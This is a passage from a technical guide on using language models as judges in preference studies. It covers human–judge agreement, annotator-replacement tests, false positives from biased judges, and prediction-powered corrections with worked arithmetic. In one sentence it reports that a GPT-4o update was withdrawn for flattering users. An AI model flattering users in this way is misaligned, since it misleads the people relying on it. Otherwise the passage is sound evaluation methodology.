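The comparison is easy to get wrong when several people have rated each item. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three studies of judges that rated code summaries, the messages programmers write to explain a change, and the readability of code. In the readability study, Mistral Large's ratings agreed with the median of nine people's ratings at 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the nine people agreed with one another at only 0.23. Comparing these two figures favors the judge, because a median is steadier than one person's rating. When the researchers instead compared each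 person with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. The judge was no longer ahead, although with 124 pieces of code, the gap between 0.28 and 0.40 could be due to chance.

Judges can also appear to outperform people on the items that people dispute most, because selecting items that certain raters disagreed about guarantees that those raters will look unreliable. On the most disputed summaries of Python code, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of content agreed with the median human rating at 0.41, while agreement among the people was about zero. He et al. then put a person in the judge's place, used the other raters' disagreements to pick the disputed items, and found that this person showed a similar lead.

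Three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all agreed with the median rating significantly less than a held-out person did, on every criterion in all three studies. They didn't reliably improve on the older judges either, since each agreed with the median rating more closely than the original study's best judge did in at most four of nine comparisons. These studies used short technical texts, and the gap between judges and people may be different for stories or advice.

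A judge can agree with human readers as often as another reader would and still distort the win rate. Two readers drawn at random from the same group will often disagree, but on average neither favours the method more than the other. A judge may disagree with readers just as often but prefer the method's output in most of those cases, which inflates the win rate.

### Agreement across prompts and within them

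When a judge scores answers one at a time, its scores can correlate well with people's even if it always gives the worse of two answers to the same prompt the higher score. Suppose people rate two birthday greetings 8 and 9, and two sonnets about tax law 3 and 4. The judge gives the greetings 9 and 8 and the sonnets 4 and 3. It prefers the worse greeting and the worse sonnet, but the correlation across all four texts is 0.92 because both the judge and the people rate the greetings far above the sonnets.

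A milder version of this happened in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a study from March 2026. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but at only 0.27 after the study removed each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores and four fifths of the variation in the reference scores.

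The study then used GPT-5's scores to pick the best of the four answers. These picks achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in 67% of comparisons. When it compared two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, pairwise judging did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget.

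The exact figures are uncertain because the reference scores came with the dataset and were not new human votes. But all five judges in a follow-up test also had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 overall, 0.70 within prompts) to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 0.23). Including a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

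According to the study, overall correlation is a reasonable check when researchers rank whole models over many prompts. It is a poor check for a paired comparison, where differences between prompts cancel out. Researchers who score each answer separately should subtract the baseline's score from the method's on each prompt and compare that difference with the readers' verdict. In the running example, the judge's pairwise verdicts already compare two answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't inflate the 0.155.

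### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. At least three people assess the same 50 to 100 randomly drawn items, and the judge assesses them too. For pairwise verdicts, the steps are:

1. Set one reader aside. For each pair, find the share of the remaining readers who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the reader set aside.
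2. Let J be the proportion of pairs on which the judge's share is at least as high as the reader's, and H the proportion on which the reader's share is at least as high as the judge's. Pairs on which they do equally well count towards both.
3. Test whether J is greater than H − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost, and the paper uses 0.2 when the readers are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
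4. Repeat this for every reader, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the share of readers for whom the test is significant. The judge passes if this share, which the paper calls the winning rate, is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts read 100 pairs. The judge does better than the first expert on 15 pairs, worse on 20 and equally well on 65, so J is 0.80 and H is 0.85. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins against this expert (p is about 0.007), even though the expert did better more often. With ε at 0.1, the judge does not win (p is about 0.2). Because the choice of ε can decide the result, researchers should fix it before they see the data.

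Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. No model passed the test on MT-Bench. On SummEval, none passed until the prompt included four worked examples. The test is harder to pass when people disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the judge or the excluded reader is closer to the other readers.

A judge that passes can match a group of readers about as well as one of its members does, within the allowance. Its win rate can still be wrong, because the calculation ignores which answer came from the method. A judge whose errors nearly all favour the method can pass as easily as one whose errors favour neither system.

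The test also requires each reader to assess many pairs, which conflicts with the advice to recruit many readers for a few pairs each. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only 10 pairs each, which left too little data per person for a meaningful winning rate, so the paper instead reported how often the judge did at least as well as the excluded annotator.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer version, works even when different people assess different items. It repeatedly draws several human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. A judge passes if the drop is small enough, and the allowed drop is larger when people agree less to begin with. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed (35.3%). When each judge used the best of five prompting techniques, 95 passed (47.3%), though some of the increase may come from choosing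 the technique after seeing its results. The paper recommends the test only when agreement among people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to match.

### How well current judges match people

Xu and Sun also had GPT-5.2 choose the better answer in 39,716 comparisons from LMArena, leaving out ties. It matched the human vote in 68.34% of them, much less than the 85% that judges reach on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues found that the MT-Bench figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the gap may come from who voted, since graduate students cast most of the MT-Bench votes, whereas LMArena records one vote per comparison from whoever visits the site. Requiring GPT-5.2 to answer with a single letter may also have contributed. A researcher who quotes the MT-Bench figure for a method aimed at the general public is probably overstating how often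 the judge agrees with people.

Model judges match people less well on creative writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings from human readers and a model judge for 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. The raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it. The table gives some of the average ratings.

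| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets of stories much alike, giving the AI stories clearly higher ratings on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity. The judge gave the AI stories significantly higher ratings on all 11, and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of them, including creativity. If a method and its baseline are both language models, a judge like this would score nearly every pair as a tie.

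Tutone and colleagues checked whether the judge did better at ranking the human stories, where its scores varied more. Its rank correlation with readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, the quality closest to length and detail. The study used one judge, which scored each story separately. A pairwise judge might distinguish more of the stories, but it would not necessarily agree with readers about which was better.

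Low correlations can also come from disagreement among the human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges and three people rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. But on how comprehensive the reasoning was, the people agreed with one another at an alpha of just 0.09, compared with 0.41 among the judges, so even a perfect judge would have struggled to predict the human ratings.

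### False findings at high agreement

Arawjo warns mainly against a common routine in which researchers check a judge against people, report high agreement, and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this routine using judges with various biases and amounts of random error. The conditions were truly equal, so any significant difference was a false positive.

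With ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, false positives were most common when *quadratic-weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between about 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers usually call that level of agreement "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when kappa exceeded 0.99. With continuous scores, the rate kept rising as the judge's correlation with people rose. Verdicts with two possible values, such as "method" or "baseline", were safer because a higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but a strongly biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

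Reducing a judge's random error raises its agreement with people, but also makes its bias easier to detect and to mistake for a real difference. Suppose two groups of 300 texts are equally good, people's scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge scores one group 0.2 points too high. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its scores have a correlation of about 0.55 with people's, and a standard test finds a false difference 27% of the time. If the random error falls to 0.5 points, the correlation rises to 0.89 and the false-positive rate to 59%, although the bias is the same size.

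Arawjo shows the same problem with an invented researcher and 860 real essays, written on four topics by US students learning English. The researcher wants to know whether writing quality differs between topics, and takes the sensible precaution of averaging each essay's scores from six judges, each from a different company. As a further precaution, two people rate 30 randomly chosen essays per topic without knowing the topic group. Their average ratings agree with the judges' at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66, which is "substantial" agreement by the usual standards.

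The difference between topics in the judges' scores is highly significant (p = 0.00019). Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly, and essays on distance learning score 0.17 points below essays on positive attitudes. But trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores show no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Their averages for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15.

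The judges' errors differed by topic. On average, they scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. This created a 0.21-point gap between the two topics, more than twice the largest gap in the trained raters' averages. An equal error on every topic would have cancelled out. The problem didn't show up in kappa because kappa pooled all four topics, and errors this small barely affect agreement on individual essays. Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times, and the median kappa was still 0.63, so a new sample would usually have reassured the researcher again without changing the false finding.

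The six judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might make smaller errors. The essays in each group also answered different prompts, whereas a method and its baseline answer the same ones. When comparing a method with its baseline, a judge's bias about a topic therefore largely cancels, but a bias about style may remain.

Such a bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, this time with simulated data, a new prompt made a model's feedback shorter and raised its quality by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale. The judge's scores favored longer feedback and showed no difference between the prompts, even though their agreement with the human ratings was 0.83.

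In the running example, a 9-point lean in the judge would be enough to produce a significant result by itself. If people had no preference between the two systems and the judge chose the method in 59% of pairs, a test on the judge's 600 verdicts would show a significant advantage for the method about 99% of the time.

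## Combining human labels and judge verdicts in one estimate

In the running example, people preferred the method in 58% of the 100 pairs they read, and the judge preferred it in 66% of all 600. The human figure is unbiased but imprecise. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's win rate, which is precise but probably too high, and uses the human-labelled sample to correct it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2023 for settings where real measurements are scarce and model predictions are plentiful.

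### Correcting the judge by its average error

The judge assessed 500 pairs that nobody has read and chose the method in 329 of them, or 65.8%. On the 100 pairs that people did read, the judge chose the method in 67% and people chose it in 58%, so the judge's win rate was 9 points too high. The researchers drew those 100 pairs at random, so the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest. Correcting for it gives

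65.8% + (58% − 67%) = 56.8%

In general, let n be the number of labelled pairs and m the number of unlabelled ones. Write Yₙ for people's win rate on the labelled pairs, Jₙ for the judge's win rate on the same pairs, and Jₘ for the judge's win rate on the others. Then

estimate = Jₘ + (Yₙ − Jₙ)

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. If a judge always chose the method, the method's judged win rate would be 100% on both sets, and the formula would give 100% + (58% − 100%) = 58%, the same as the estimate from human labels alone.

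It is tempting to subtract 9 points from the judge's 66% and keep its narrow interval. The result would be 57%, with an interval from 53% to 61%, and the method's lead would look significant. Arawjo warns against this shortcut because the 9 points are themselves an estimate from 100 pairs, with a standard error of 5.3 points. The correct variance includes both sources of error:

variance = Var(J)/m + Var(Y − J)/n

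Here Y and J are the verdicts of people and the judge on a single pair, with 1 for the method and 0 for the baseline. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.658 × 0.342 = 0.225. The difference Y − J is 1 on 10 labelled pairs, −1 on 19 and 0 on 71, so its variance is 0.29 − 0.09² = 0.282. The total is

0.225/500 + 0.282/100 = 0.00045 + 0.00282 = 0.00327

The standard error is the square root of this, or 5.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 68%.

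This interval is wider than the one from the 100 human labels alone, which runs from 48% to 68% by the simple formula. The human verdicts have a variance of only 0.244, and subtracting the judge's verdicts from them increased the variance. Judging more prompts would barely narrow the interval, because about six sevenths of the variance comes from the labelled pairs.

### Weighting the judge by its usefulness

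Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = Yₙ + λ(Jₘ − Jₙ)

A weight of 0 leaves the human win rate unchanged, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned correction above. The difference in brackets measures how unusual the labelled sample was. In the running example, the judge chose the method in 67% of the labelled pairs but only 65.8% of the others, so the labelled sample probably favoured the method slightly. The human win rate should therefore come down a little, by an amount that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. The weight that gives the smallest variance is

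λ = Cov(Y, J) / ((1 + n/m) × Var(J))

The covariance comes from the agreement table: people and the judge both chose the method in 48% of the labelled pairs, so it is 0.48 − 0.58 × 0.67 = 0.0914. Over all 600 pairs, the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. The weight is 0.0914 / (1.2 × 0.2244), or about 0.34, and the tuned estimate is

58% + 0.34 × (65.8% − 67%) ≈ 57.6%

With N for all judged pairs, labelled and unlabelled, and ρ² for the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the variance of the tuned estimate is

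variance = Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the running example ρ² is 0.155, so the variance is 0.00244 × 0.871 = 0.00212 and the standard error is 4.6 points.

| Estimate | Method's win rate | 95% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 600 pairs | 66% | 62% to 70% | 8 points |
| People alone, 100 pairs | 58% | 48% to 68% | 19 points |
| Combined, untuned | 56.8% | 46% to 68% | 22 points |
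| Combined, tuned | 57.6% | 49% to 67% | 18 points |

The tuned interval is about 7% narrower than the one from human labels alone, and it still includes 50%. The judge's 600 verdicts added some information, but far less than the narrow interval around 66% suggested.

A second calculation gives the same estimate without a weight. The judge chose the method in 67 labelled pairs, and people agreed in 48 of them (71.6%). It chose the baseline in 33, and people preferred the method in 10 of those (30.3%). Applying these rates to the judge's 396 choices of the method and 204 choices of the baseline gives about 345 human wins in 600, or 57.6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two calculations are equivalent in large samples when there are only two possible verdicts. They can differ for scores with more than two levels, because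 the human average may not rise linearly with the judge's score. A separate rate for each score level can then give a narrower interval.

The untuned correction gives the judge a weight of 1, while using human labels alone gives it a weight of 0. The variance of the estimate is a parabola in this weight, with its minimum at the best weight, so the untuned correction has lower variance than human labels alone only if the best weight is above 0.5. When both win rates are near 50% and unlabelled pairs are plentiful, this requires the judge to agree with people on more than 75% of pairs. The judge in the running example agrees on 71%, which is below that threshold.

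In simulations by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the tuned version behaved like the untuned one when predictions were accurate, behaved like human labels alone when predictions were poor, and beat both in between. But tuning is guaranteed to do no worse than labels alone only for large samples, because researchers have to estimate the weight. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that this estimate relies on the small labelled sample even when the supply of judged pairs is unlimited. A poorly estimated weight would matter little in the running example, where a weight of 0.2 would give 57.8% and a weight of 0.5 would give 57.4%. It matters more when there are only a dozen labels and the judge's win rate differs a lot between the two sets.

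### A bias that the correction removed

In Arawjo's simulated feedback example, a new version of the prompt had a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's preference for length hid it. Using only the raw judge scores on 60 practice interviews, the estimated change was −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After the imagined user rated 15 randomly chosen outputs from each version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

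The human ratings showed that the judge underrated the new version, so the user could correct the scores without knowing that the judge favoured length. Arawjo repeated the simulation 60 times with new random data. The average gain was 0.24 points from the raw scores and 1.46 from the corrected ones, and the correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of the repetitions.

The feedback prompt and its scoring rules were real, but Arawjo generated the scores and set the length bias so that it would almost cancel the improvement. The example shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real judges hide an improvement of this size. The outcome was also a score out of 25, so the 15 labels gave more information than 15 choices between two answers would in a preference study. The correction also worked on real data in Arawjo's essay case, where it removed the false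 differences between topics.

### What the correction needs

The correction assumes that the pairs people label are chosen at random. Suppose half the prompts ask for advice and half for stories, and the judge overstates the method's advantage by 2 points on advice and 16 points on stories, or 9 points overall. If people label only the advice pairs because those are quicker to read, the untuned correction removes 2 points of the error and leaves 7. Adding more advice labels would make the estimate more precise without reducing the remaining error.

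When people score the outputs separately, they need to score both systems' answers to each sampled prompt. Arawjo's corrected tests for paired designs use only prompts with a complete set of human scores. A pairwise verdict meets this condition because it covers both answers.

The rule against tuning the judge on the labelled pairs applies here too. If the researchers reword the judge's instructions until the 9-point lean disappears on those pairs, the formula will correct almost nothing, and the judge's remaining bias will stay in the estimate. The judge's model version and instructions also have to be the same for labelled and unlabelled pairs, or its errors on one set won't represent its errors on the other.

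Most importantly, the human labels must be correct on average, because the formula assumes they are. If readers favor outputs for being long, the corrected win rate will have the same bias. If some of the "human" votes come from language models, the correction may be too small. Ordinary disagreement between readers is less serious because it widens the interval without shifting the estimate, as long as the readers represent the people the claim is about.

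The standard formulas also assume that the labelled pairs are independent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) leaves clustered data to future work. Until better methods are available, this assumption is another reason to give each reader only a few pairs.

Perfect agreement in a small sample can make the interval too narrow. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled pairs, the formula estimates its errors at zero and treats every other verdict as if a person had given it. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclosing them. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval to allow for errors the sample may have missed.

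### How many human labels the judge is worth

The *effective sample size* is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the judge. It follows from the variance of the tuned estimate:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

For the running example, this is 100 / (1 − 0.155 × 5/6), or about 115 labels, so adding the judge's verdicts is equivalent to collecting about 15 more human labels. If ρ² were 0.5, the total would be about 171.

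More judged prompts would add little. With an unlimited number, n/N shrinks to zero and 100 human labels are equivalent to 100 / (1 − 0.155), or about 118. A better judge would help much more. The table shows the effective number of labels that 100 human labels provide at different rates of agreement between the judge and a single reader, assuming both choose the method in about half the pairs.

| Agreement | ρ² | Effective labels, 600 judged pairs | Effective labels, unlimited judged pairs |
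|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 115 | 119 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 126 | 133 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 143 | 156 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 169 | 196 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 214 | 278 |

Arawjo's thresholds, a recommended minimum ρ² of 0.4 and a cut-off of 0.2, come from simulations of this gain with 1,000 judged items. They correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. At a ρ² of 0.4, the human labels were as informative as 1.57 times as many labels on average, and 1.36 times as many at the low end. At 0.6, the figure was about 2.3 times as many. At 0.2, the gain in the worst case was 6%.

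Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the software's floor of 15 items applies to these labels too. The minimum is meant to keep the correction stable and doesn't guarantee useful precision. For two closely matched systems, 30 labelled pairs alone give an interval of about ±18 points. With judge verdicts on 300 pairs and a ρ² of 0.4, those 30 labels give the precision of about 47 labels alone, and the interval is still about ±14 points.

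Disagreement between readers limits how high ρ² can go. By the earlier estimate for GDPval, a single expert gives the majority verdict on 82% of pairs. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would therefore agree with that expert 82% of the time, for a ρ² of about 0.41. Even this perfect judge would only just reach Arawjo's recommended level on similar material. A second human expert used in place of the judge would agree with the first on 71% of pairs, for a ρ² of about 0.17, which is below the lower threshold. A low ρ² can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that readers have different tastes, or both. Arawjo recommends combining people and judges only where people would show substantial agreement with one another, and many studies of stories and style don't meet that standard.

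Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, express the same gain as a reduction in the human labels needed. With plenty of judged items, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 gives the same precision with about 40% fewer human labels. They compared pairs of systems on six machine translation datasets, with each translation scored by both people and automatic metrics. For each source text, they took the difference between the two systems' scores, then correlated the human and automatic differences. The human and automatic scales don't have to match, because the weight also converts one into the other.

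Gao and colleagues argue that researchers should value a judge by how many labels it saves rather than by how well it agrees with people. A judge that usually picks the answer people dislike has a negative correlation with them, but the saving depends on the square of that correlation, which is positive, and a negative weight turns the judge's verdicts into useful information. The correction can therefore use any consistent relationship between the two sets of verdicts, even when the judge is consistently wrong.

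A researcher can use ρ² to estimate how many human labels a study needs. Detecting a true win rate of 58% takes about 411 labels without a judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives the rule that a judge reduces this number by a fraction of about ρ², which would leave about 347 labels in the running example. But the rule assumes far more judged pairs than labelled ones. With only 600 pairs in total, solving the effective-sample-size formula for n gives about 389 labels, so the judge would save 22 labels, worth about $18 at the rate Pfaff and colleagues paid. With a ρ² of 0.5 and 10,000 judged pairs, about 210 labels would be enough. A judge is therefore most useful when it is accurate and the pool of prompts is large.

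### Correcting with the judge's error rates

An older approach comes from medicine, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two rates. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of people's choices of the method that it also gives to the method, and its *specificity* is the share of people's choices of the baseline that it also gives to the baseline. In the running example, sensitivity is 48/58 = 0.828 and specificity is 23/42 = 0.548. The Rogan–Gladen formula then finds the human win rate that would produce the judge's 65.8%:

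(0.658 + 0.548 − 1) / (0.828 + 0.548 − 1) ≈ 0.548

The estimate of 54.8% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 80%. The interval is wide because dividing by 0.375 multiplies every error in the numerator by about 2.7, and because the two rates come from only 58 and 42 pairs. The formula also uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, which leaves out the direct evidence that people preferred the method in 58% of the labelled pairs.

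Chen and colleagues tested the alternatives on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They had 414 to 494 votes for each comparison, treated a random 10% as labelled, and hid the rest. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, repeated the random split 1,000 times, and checked how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate computed from all the human votes.

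| Method | How often the interval contained the human win rate | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Anywhere from 0% to nearly 100% of splits | Not comparable, since the intervals are invalid |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Untuned correction | Slightly more than 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned correction | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide includes nearly every possible win rate, so it is uninformative even with perfect coverage. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than even the untuned correction unless the judge is perfect. They found that estimating the win rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood worked about as well as the tuned correction, because it also uses the human verdicts directly.

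The judges seem to have added nothing in these tests. The study compared ways of using a judge but did not include an estimate from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels, the simple formula gives that estimate a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the tuned correction's. This is plausible given the judges' error rates, which imply a ρ² of about 0.22 at best and 0.02 at worst.

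Using error rates from an earlier study avoids collecting new labels, but those rates may not hold in a new comparison. GPT-4o mini's specificity was 0.74 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when it was Qwen3-235B, though both figures come from fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference may be chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a newer version of this approach, which builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can allow judge performance to differ between parts of the test set. For an ordinary comparison with a random labelled sample, the tuned correction is simpler and at least as precise as the standard alternatives.

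### The limit on label savings

A cleverer formula would not save many more labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

if both people and the judge give yes-or-no verdicts, the labels are a random sample, and the method doesn't use other information about the prompts. The tuned correction already reaches the best possible precision under these conditions. In the running example the limit is 1.18, however many pairs the judge assesses.

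The paper is better known for a second result, summarized in its subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is correct no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, so adding the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of labels. This limit applies, for example, if a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge assesses 90% of its answers correctly, because the judge then makes mistakes as often as the model does.

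This factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to the running example, because the judge's agreement with people (71%) is higher than the method's win rate (58%). For the same reason, it usually won't apply to comparisons between closely matched systems. But doubling the effective number of human labels requires a ρ² of at least 0.5, or about 85% agreement when the systems are evenly matched. Judges reach that level on MT-Bench when ties are excluded, but GPT-5.2 reached only 68% on LMArena, so the gain in most preference studies will probably be much less than a doubling.

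When one system usually wins, high agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any human labels. If people prefer the method in 90% of pairs and the judge picks it in a random 90% of pairs, the two will agree on about 82% of pairs, but ρ² is zero, so the judge saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges. When GPT-4 judged the six MT-Bench models, the gain was close to a factor of two for some models but always below it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference had rarely found gains above 50%. An equivalent method from 2018 improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of the time.

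Letting the judge express uncertainty can further reduce the number of human labels needed. Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU with the probability it gave to each answer, and efficiency improved consistently. A researcher who runs a pairwise judge in both orders can similarly score a pair as 1 if the method wins both times, 0 if it loses both times and 0.5 if the result changes. The 0.5 marks the pairs on which the judge is least dependable, and the formula for the tuned correction works unchanged with these scores.

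Xu and Sun note that gains from the tuned correction are often small in practice, which they attribute to its use of a single weight for every item. If a judge tends to agree with readers on advice but disagree with them on stories, the two relationships can cancel out and leave an overall correlation near zero. Xu and Sun's method uses the judge only where its predictions are informative. In the running example, this could mean setting the judge's score to zero on every story pair, labelled or not. The estimate stays unbiased because the same rule applies to both sets, and the human verdicts on stories still count. However, the researchers have to learn where the judge is informative, and 100 labels divided among many types of prompt provide little evidence about each type.

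### Using several judges

The correction accepts any prediction of the human verdict, so several judges can enter as one combined predictor. Researchers first collect human verdicts on some separate pairs, perhaps from a pilot study. They then fit a formula that predicts those verdicts from the judges' verdicts on the same pairs, for example

predicted preference = a + b₁J₁ + b₂J₂ + b₃J₃

Here J₁ and J₂ might be pairwise verdicts from judges made by two companies, and J₃ the difference between separate scores for the two answers. The researchers fix the coefficients, apply the formula to all 600 pairs, and use the result in place of the single judge's verdict. They then use the 100 labelled pairs to correct the combined prediction as before. A badly fitted formula gives a wider interval than a well-fitted one would, but it doesn't bias the estimate. If the researchers fitted the formula on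 those same 100 pairs, its predictions would look too accurate and the interval could be too narrow.

As with effective votes, the benefit depends on how much the judges overlap. Suppose each of k judges has a squared correlation of ρ² with people, and any two judges' verdicts have a correlation of r. The best combination then has

combined ρ² = kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a second judge is as good as the first and their verdicts correlate at 0.5, the combined ρ² rises from 0.155 to about 0.21. The 100 labels are then worth about 121, compared with 115 for one judge. Adding more such judges could raise this to at most about 135.

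Running every judge on every pair can waste money if the best judge is expensive. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which combinations of judges to run, and how many times, within a fixed budget. For example, a cheap judge might assess 10,000 pairs and an expensive judge 1,000 of them. The expensive judge's verdicts then correct the cheap judge's, and human labels correct the expensive judge's.

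To plan this, researchers first estimate how closely each judge's verdicts track people's and the other judges', using a small initial sample or an existing labelled dataset. Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested the method with judges of different sizes, different amounts of reasoning and debates between judges, and got lower errors than existing methods did for the same budget. The plans relied mainly on cheap judges when the budget was small and added expensive ones as it grew. For a study with 600 pairs, this planning would probably not be worth the effort, since the second judge in the example above adds only as much precision as six more human labels.

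## Reading the combined result, with published examples

The combined estimate for the running example was 57.6%, well below the judge's 66%. The claim the researchers can make depends mostly on whether people and judges favour the same system, and on how precisely the human study measured preference.

| Result | Likely explanations | Next check | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and judges both favour the method | Readers do prefer it, perhaps only because it writes longer or more flattering answers | Compare it with a baseline told to write at the same length, and have someone check the facts | "Readers like ours prefer the method on prompts like these, in about X% of comparisons." |
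| Judges favour it and people are undecided | The advantage is real but the human sample is too small to detect it, or the judges lean towards the method's style | Count which system gains when judges and people disagree, then collect more human verdicts | "Model judges prefer the method. Our study could not establish whether people do." |
| People favour it and judges do not | The judges miss or penalise what people like, call too many ties, or the human sample was lucky | Read the pairs on which they disagree, and repeat the human study on new pairs | "People prefer the method in about X% of comparisons. Our judges did not detect this." |
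| Judge protocols disagree | The difference is too small to show in separate scores, or it lies in style that sways direct comparisons | Rerun each protocol and compare each with the human verdicts | "Judges prefer the method in direct comparisons but do not score it higher." |

Agreement between people and judges is the best of these results, but both can have the same weakness. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had done well with users and in automated tests.

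An "undecided" human result may or may not rule out a large preference. The running example's 58 wins in 100 do not. If people had instead chosen the method in 510 of 1,000 comparisons, the interval would run from about 48% to 54%. That result would also be undecided, but it would show that the judge's 66% is far too high an estimate of how often people prefer the method.

When people favour the method and the judges don't, the judges' result doesn't override the human one in the combined estimate just because the judges assessed more pairs. Suppose people prefer the method in 64 of 100 pairs, while the judge splits evenly on those pairs and on another 500. The judge's win rate for the method is 50% in both sets, so the combined estimate stays at the human figure of 64%.

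If protocols give different results, the human sample can show which one matches people's verdicts most closely, but the main result should still come from the protocol the researchers chose in advance.

### Stories written from instructions given in stages

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) asked whether models write worse stories when the user adds requirements one at a time. They gave each of 160 story briefs to six open models twice, once in a single message and once with the same requirements spread over five to nine messages, with a reply after each. This produced 960 matched pairs of final stories.

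Model judges, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored every story with no information about how the brief had been given to the model that wrote it. Three volunteers rated both stories in 50 of the pairs on the same 1-to-5 scales. In the table, a positive difference favours the whole brief, and alpha measures agreement among the volunteers.

| Quality | Judges' difference, 960 pairs | People's difference, 50 pairs | 95% interval for people | Alpha |
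|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.31 to 0.74 | 0.20 |
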